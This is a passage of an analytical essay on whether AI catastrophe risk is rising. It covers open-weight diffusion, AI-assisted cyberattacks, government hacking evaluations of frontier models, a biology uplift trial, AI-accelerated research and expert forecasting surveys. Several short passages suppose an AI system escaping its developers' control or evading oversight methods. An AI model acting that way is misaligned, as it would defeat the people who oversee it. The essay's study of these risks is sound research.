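Raschka's figures can be used to check an earlier projection for the same date. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap between open-weight models and the frontier on one popular index, and the gap reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this projection because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Open-weight models were still about three months behind on that date, so the average was the better guide.

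The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that smaller ones that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by a year or less. If these gaps hold, a capability that only the best closed models have in December 2026 will reach open-weight models between March and July 2027, and home computers by the end of that year. The spread of such capabilities is easier to forecast than progress at the frontier, because somebody has already demonstrated them and only the delay is uncertain.

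Diffusion by itself could raise the risk for only a limited time. If the best models stopped improving, the others would catch up within a year or so at their recent pace. After that, only lower prices and new users would add to the risk, and the number of users can't grow forever. The risk could keep rising for longer only if the best models kept improving, so in practice this view depends on the one about capability.

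### Whether access turns into harm

The effects of wide access should appear first in hacking, because an attacker needs little besides a computer. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software patching had reached record rates but there was still no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Polls of US households found no increase in cyber incidents, but this may be because the polls ended in September.

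NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to break into networks. Security testers built such tools to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with closed models bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

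These attackers exploit no new weaknesses. The agents are quicker and more thorough than human attackers without such tools, and they cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least for now. The NCSC judged that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

That judgement is only partly reassuring. Organisations have known about good practice for years, and many still don't follow it. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, and an AI agent can now find it in minutes. Attackers didn't need a new capability for attacks to increase, only cheaper attempts, much as the diffusion argument predicts. An earlier NCSC forecast for the period up to 2027 expected this pattern too. It said that AI would very probably bring more intrusions through improved versions of existing methods, and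 that most groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. (The agency was reporting on the success of its own forecast, admittedly.)

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI helps weaker attackers in particular. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes people with little skill working at the technical level of far more capable ones. But Anthropic can only observe misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers have good reason to use open-weight models instead. A rise in computer break-ins is also weak evidence about the chance of extinction, or of a single attack that kills a tenth of humanity.

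Biological weapons could plausibly kill that many people, but making one takes physical skill as well as knowledge. The central quantity is uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured it. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

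Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

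So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and substantial help. Taken at face value, the estimate would raise a 1% risk in the earlier formula to about 1.4%. A tenfold increase in the number of people with access would raise it much more.

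Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of uplift based on test scores.

The trial also tested only the models available between late June and late August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. By February 2026, the best model's time horizon on software tasks was about five times as long as GPT-5's. Software tasks differ from laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. Their trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps.

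### The help that defenders get

Defenders can use cheaper AI too. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI speeds up familiar work for both attackers and defenders, and that falling costs change the economics for both. Software companies did a record amount of patching in the summer of 2026, before attacks rose. If defenders find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers find and use them, wider access could lower the risk.

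Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders for now. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker with a working method can use it, but a defender who finds a weakness still has to persuade an organisation to fix it, and few organisations would let an AI agent change vital systems unsupervised. Chismon thinks defenders can do a good deal to solve this problem.

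Defenders also have a head start when a capability first appears in a closed model, because its developer can give them access before anyone else. Bostrom similarly argues for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He imagined that a new weapon might stay in specialists' hands for several years before ordinary people could use it. For skills that need only software, the gap between closed and open-weight models now gives defenders three to seven months. That is long enough to write and distribute a patch, but probably too short to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the world.

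## The view that the risk rises in sudden steps

Growing capability and wider access would both make the risk climb gradually. Some people expect it to jump instead. AI systems might be harmless in some respect for years and then, within a few weeks, become able to do something very dangerous. Trends in chip sales or prices would give little warning of that, and safeguards that worked in one month could fail in the next. (Bostrom's "step risk" is a different idea, despite the name, since the transition it refers to may take a long time.)

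Computing power, money and research effort grow fairly smoothly, so anyone who expects the risk to jump has to explain why. There are three main explanations. An AI system may be nearly incapable of completing a long task until its reliability passes some threshold. AI may speed up the research that improves AI. And a developer may release a capability to everybody at once.

### Thresholds in long tasks

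Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability r, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A system whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% looks only slightly better in tests of single steps. On a 50-step task, the same system goes from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

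How sudden this is depends on how fast mistakes become rarer. For a long task of n steps, the chance of success is close to e^(−nf), where f is the chance of a mistake on each step. For the chance of success to rise from 10% to 90%, f must fall about 22-fold, however many steps the task has, though the rise starts later for longer tasks. A 22-fold fall is about 4.5 halvings, which would take four and a half years if f halved once a year, but only nine months if it halved every two months.

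Real results are often more gradual than this. GPT-5's time horizons imply a success curve on which the horizon would have to double about eight times for the success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. At four months per doubling, that would take more than two and a half years. But the curve averages over many tasks, and success on any one of them may rise much more abruptly.

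The arithmetic also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish long tasks with mediocre reliability, and so can one that is free to start again. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, about 140 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Thresholds therefore matter most where a system can't recover from its first failure or try again, for example because the failure alerts the people on guard. An AI system trying to escape human control might get only one chance, while a criminal who can attack thousands of companies can usually keep trying.

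### Tests that went from failure to success

The strongest recent evidence for jumps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute builds simulated computer networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

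No model had completed the attack before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a much less dramatic rise in the average number of steps completed, from 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22 for Mythos Preview. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended an attempt, those averages would imply complete attacks in about 22% of attempts for Opus 4.6 and 46% for Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, zero and three complete attacks are compatible with those rates. The first complete attack, though a milestone, may therefore have resulted from a fairly ordinary improvement.

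Progress over the following months was also uneven but not abrupt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In three of ten attempts, it also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

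The institute meanwhile spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route in the earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in.

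| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in hacking ability since April. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said its staff had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

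Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has some access to the network. The test therefore can't show that a model could break in from outside. The error matters less when comparing the models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. The institute also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. If so, the gap between the models is smaller than it appears in the table.

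Two other conditions matter more for the risk. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network to notice and respond to an intruder during those 15 or 42 hours. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also switched off. But the network had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in than they would have at a typical company. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

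The same improvement looks more gradual on a different set of tests. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber challenges, which involve real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.) Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges. These gains are smaller than the one on Zero Energy, where the newer model went from never succeeding to always succeeding. This difference follows from the threshold arithmetic when one test requires a long unbroken chain of successes and the other contains many separate challenges.

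Outside hacking, one of the fastest climbs was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that players start without being told the rules, which they have to work out by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, with a paper also called *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every puzzle and the most advanced models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz relays in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

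The same model's scores differed by nearly 30 points in the same month because of the setup alone. The setup doesn't explain most of the climb, though, since the model reached 70% without any special setup. But two results eight months apart aren't enough to tell whether the score jumped or rose steeply throughout. It also isn't obvious how solving puzzles relates to the chance of catastrophe.

### AI that speeds up AI research

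Feedback could produce a sudden rise in risk even without a threshold. Suppose the first year of progress in AI doubles the speed of AI research, and each further equal amount of progress doubles it again. The second amount then takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on. In this simple version of what people call recursive self-improvement, any amount of progress takes less than two years in total.

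AI that speeds up AI research leads to runaway progress only if the research doesn't get harder in the meantime. If each advance doubles the speed of research but also makes the next advance twice as difficult, each advance takes as long as the last and progress stays steady. Work that AI can't do sets another limit. If AI completed 80% of research instantly and left the remaining 20% unchanged, research would go only five times as fast. A doubling of research speed could therefore mean that runaway progress has begun, or that AI has taken over about half of the work and will soon get stuck on the rest.

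METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held some 15 interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

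METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it is very uncertain about this figure. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

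Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it could reasonably disagree. The public figures also depend on which models the analysis includes. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

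Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support the view that capability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise grew at its old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. If he is right, people who could see only public models mistook a lasting acceleration for a single step.

Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes how the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment. The News International reported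 that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google DeepMind, or automated the parts that were holding it back. Kavukcuoglu's remark could also reflect a change within two months, or a looser use of the term than in the October report, and it included no new measurements. METR's assessment has the advantage of coming from an outside evaluator, but METR couldn't publish its best evidence. Google DeepMind's finding is a self-assessment.

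A confirmed doubling would be faster than most people had expected, but it would not yet be a runaway. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which used a somewhat different measure, reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Signs of a runaway would include a speed-up that keeps growing from one model to the next and also grows in the parts of research that still depend on people. METR's public figures show roughly one change of pace, from before October 2025 to after it.

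### Sudden deployment

A capability can also grow smoothly inside a company and reach the rest of the world all at once. A developer may train a model privately for months and then release it to millions of people in a day, and existing chips can run a great many copies of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if important institutions come to depend on the same models, the institutions may fail together, so a flaw that would have been a local problem could affect all of them.

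Developers can break such a step into smaller ones. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about a week before its release. OpenAI then gave the public a version with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive one for approved security specialists, whose use it monitors. It had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, which applies to a model that can, for instance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general aim. The institute's results support the rating. They also mean that whether the release was gradual or sudden depended largely on safeguards that the institute had switched off for its test.

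An open-weight release can't be staged in the same way, because the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its users afterwards. The AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lagged in hacking skill up to February 2026, but cautions that this lag does not predict whether they will match later jumps such as Mythos Preview's. If an open-weight model did match such a jump, everyone would get the new capability on the same day, without safeguards.

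A sudden step could also happen entirely inside a company. AI developers have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that developers can run these models with vastly more computing power than any customer can. If such a model escaped its developers' control, the public might have had no earlier sign that it existed.

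### Whether the jumps come from the yardstick

The main objection to this view is that many jumps result from how people measure AI. Researchers have already had this argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collected abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent. On some arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this, and if harmless abilities could appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

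Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. The usual score gave an arithmetic answer credit only if every digit was right. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly with size. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition systems by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

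Later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, they could use this to predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. So changing the score does not remove every jump, but some of the remaining jumps can be predicted.

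The 2023 reply rests on the same arithmetic as the case for thresholds. An answer with several digits is a task with several steps, and all-or-nothing scoring turns steady progress on each step into a sudden rise in the score for the whole task. The right score depends on what partial success achieves in the world. A burglar who gets through nine of ten doors leaves with nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring suits burglary better, and the jump it shows is real. The number of doors passed still gives earlier warning, because it rises first. For The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed would have given that warning.

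The evidence that general progress has jumped is also mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described them best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training.

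Total growth can speed up even when none of the parts is growing faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total grew faster, although neither company's growth rate had changed.

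### From a jump in scores to a jump in risk

When the AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, many people had good reason to raise their estimates of the risk. Nothing had become more dangerous that day, since GPT-6 Astra was already in public use, but people had learned more about what it could do. How far an estimate should move depends on what the person expected beforehand. If someone had given a 50% chance that these models could beat such a network, learning that they can would at most double the part of their risk estimate that depends on it, whereas if they had given 2%, it could multiply that part by 50.

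Reports of real attacks can jump suddenly for the same reason. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre announced that exploitation had risen since September, so the public learned in one day of an increase that had taken place over months.

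NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written in response to Zero Energy, tells organisations that progress in AI has changed the risks they face. That is a reasonable judgement about break-ins, but the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control may have changed much less. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating exceptional performance on one task as evidence for a complete path to extinction, because every other stage needs its own evidence. METR drew a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

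Evidence of a jump in risk would have to account for the obstacles that normally stand between a capability and a catastrophe. For misuse, researchers would have to test successive models with their safeguards on, against defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, and find that the success rate rises sharply from one model to the next. Defences would also have to have improved by less than the models did, with no other obstacle left to stop an attack from becoming a catastrophe. For loss of control, the strongest evidence would be that oversight methods which reliably caught one model's attempts to evade them regularly missed its successor's.

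The institute plans to test attacks from outside Zero Energy separately from attacks that begin with a foothold. In April it said it would also build networks with active monitoring and real-time response. If a model went from never succeeding to always succeeding on those networks with its public safeguards on, the case for a sudden rise in the risk from hacking would be much stronger.

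## The view that pooled forecasts can track the risk

Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a test result takes judgement. After GPT-6 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run, somebody still had to judge how much that mattered, given the state of safeguards, the likely reactions of governments and many other factors. Some people think forecasters can make such judgements well enough to be useful if they use a disciplined method. An organiser puts precisely worded questions to many informed people, pays them for accuracy and for arguments that persuade others, pools their answers, and later repeats the exercise. The pooled estimate then reflects every kind of evidence at once, and changes in it show which way opinion is moving.

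The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, admits that an ordinary tournament is badly suited to forecasting existential risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right about these risks, and that early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers have therefore had to find other ways to reward good forecasts.

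Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are independent, the average of a hundred forecasts has a hundredth of the error variance of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts only about halves the variance, and averaging a million would do hardly any better. Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, and people who think about AI catastrophe are likely to share errors because they have mostly read the same few arguments.

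### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for a second round of debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts.

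The tournament used the 10% definition of a global catastrophe and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Its median forecasts for AI were as follows.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
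| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and months of argument barely changed their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people seek confirmation of their existing views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

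The specialists were not typical AI researchers. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Also, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect a general outlook rather than a view about AI. This is less of a problem for measuring trends. A pessimistic person's estimates may be too high every year, but if the pessimism stays constant, changes in the estimates can still be informative. This is a good reason to question the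 same people repeatedly.

### Paying people to predict each other

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction. Participants could earn it by persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other participants would answer (reciprocal scoring).

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which an organiser divides good forecasters into two teams that work separately. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and wins a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between their prediction and that median. A forecaster who expects the other team to look hard for the truth does best by doing the same.

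In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. They would say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, since nobody gains by changing an answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, only 500 million can win. The argument assumes that everyone who does the work gets the same answer, but not that the answer is right.

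Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomized experiment on questions with known outcomes. Forecasters who predicted each other's forecasts were as accurate as forecasters whose scores depended on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used the same method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight.

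The method can penalize forecasters for using private information. If a forecaster has read a revealing article in an obscure language, they can expect a better score by ignoring it unless the other team is likely to have found it too. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams mostly solve the problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That answer works less well for AI because companies keep important evidence confidential, so an employee who has seen an unreleased model knows that almost nobody on the other team has seen it.

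In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not necessarily make the lower figures more trustworthy. The journal version of the results found that participants strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, perhaps because they assumed that others thought as they did. Since most people in the group gave low figures, a sceptic who made the same assumption would have predicted their forecasts more accurately without knowing any more about AI.

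### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month and is due to continue for three years. The panel includes more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. In the first three rounds, about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), so a great deal of uncertainty would remain even if the experts resolved their disagreements.

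The ninth round, in May and June 2026, asked about global catastrophe. Participants gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a given scenario, in this case for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Scenario for AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
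|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI. Rapid progress multiplies the estimates by five for the two later dates and by about twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists told the Forecasting Research Institute that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

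The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Some experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, including war and engineered disease. An expert who reasons this way will give AI a larger share than one who treats those routes as separate dangers, even if both expect the same number of disasters.

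In principle, conditional forecasts are a convenient way to track the risk. Suppose only the two scenarios are possible. If the chance of rapid progress is 20%, the risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If news about AI raises that chance to 60%, forecasters can update the risk to 6.8% without reconsidering how catastrophes happen.

The first of two difficulties with this is that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster may predict more deaths with the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, experts may associate rapid AI progress with fierce competition between companies, which could add danger at any speed of progress.

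The second difficulty is finding the chance of rapid progress. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030. But a person who is certain that progress will be slow could answer 23% if they expect 23% of the panel to see it differently. So could a person who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens. Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected figure can't serve as a weight in the calculation above.

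By the eighth round, the panel was using a similar but clearer question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of whether more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The outcome still depends on the panel's judgment, but the forecasts are now probabilities.

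The panel's most useful risk question may be about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both think there is a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For experts, this implies overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Forecasters will learn within a few years whether these estimates were reasonable, but they may learn little from this about forecasting a catastrophe ten million times as deadly.

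### The trend the figures imply

All the catastrophe figures above are cumulative. To find the average annual risk between two dates, take the cumulative risks P₁ and P₂ at those dates and calculate

ln((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)) / number of years

For the tournament's AI experts between 2050 and 2100, this is ln(0.95/0.88)/50, or about 0.15% a year. The table treats each date as the end of that year.

| Forecast | From the survey to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
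|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 2026 panel experts, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 2026 panel experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In the tournament, both groups' figures imply that the annual risk of catastrophe is highest between 2030 and 2050. For the experts, it is nearly six times as high as before 2030. In the panel's rapid scenario, the risk is already high and falls over time, as one would expect from a transition risk, though the difference between the first two periods is too small to be meaningful. In the slow scenario, the risk peaks later.

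For extinction, by contrast, the superforecasters' figures imply an annual risk almost five times as high after 2050 as in the twenty years before, while the AI experts' figures imply that it falls by more than a quarter. Two groups can therefore disagree about whether the risk is rising or falling, as well as about its size.

A curve of pooled forecasts may not match any one person's forecast. Suppose three forecasters put the risk by 2050 at 4%, 2% and 0%, and the risk by 2100 at 4%, 2% and 10%. The medians are 2% and 4%, which suggests that the risk is split about evenly between the two periods. But the first two forecasters expect no risk after 2050, and the third expects all of it after then. Counting how many people expect the risk to rise therefore requires the individual forecasts.

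The tournament figures do show that a person can report a rising risk without having changed their mind. Anyone who shared the experts' median view in 2022 already expected the annual risk to climb around 2030, so they could truthfully say in 2026 that the risk was rising.

### Why the two studies do not form a time series

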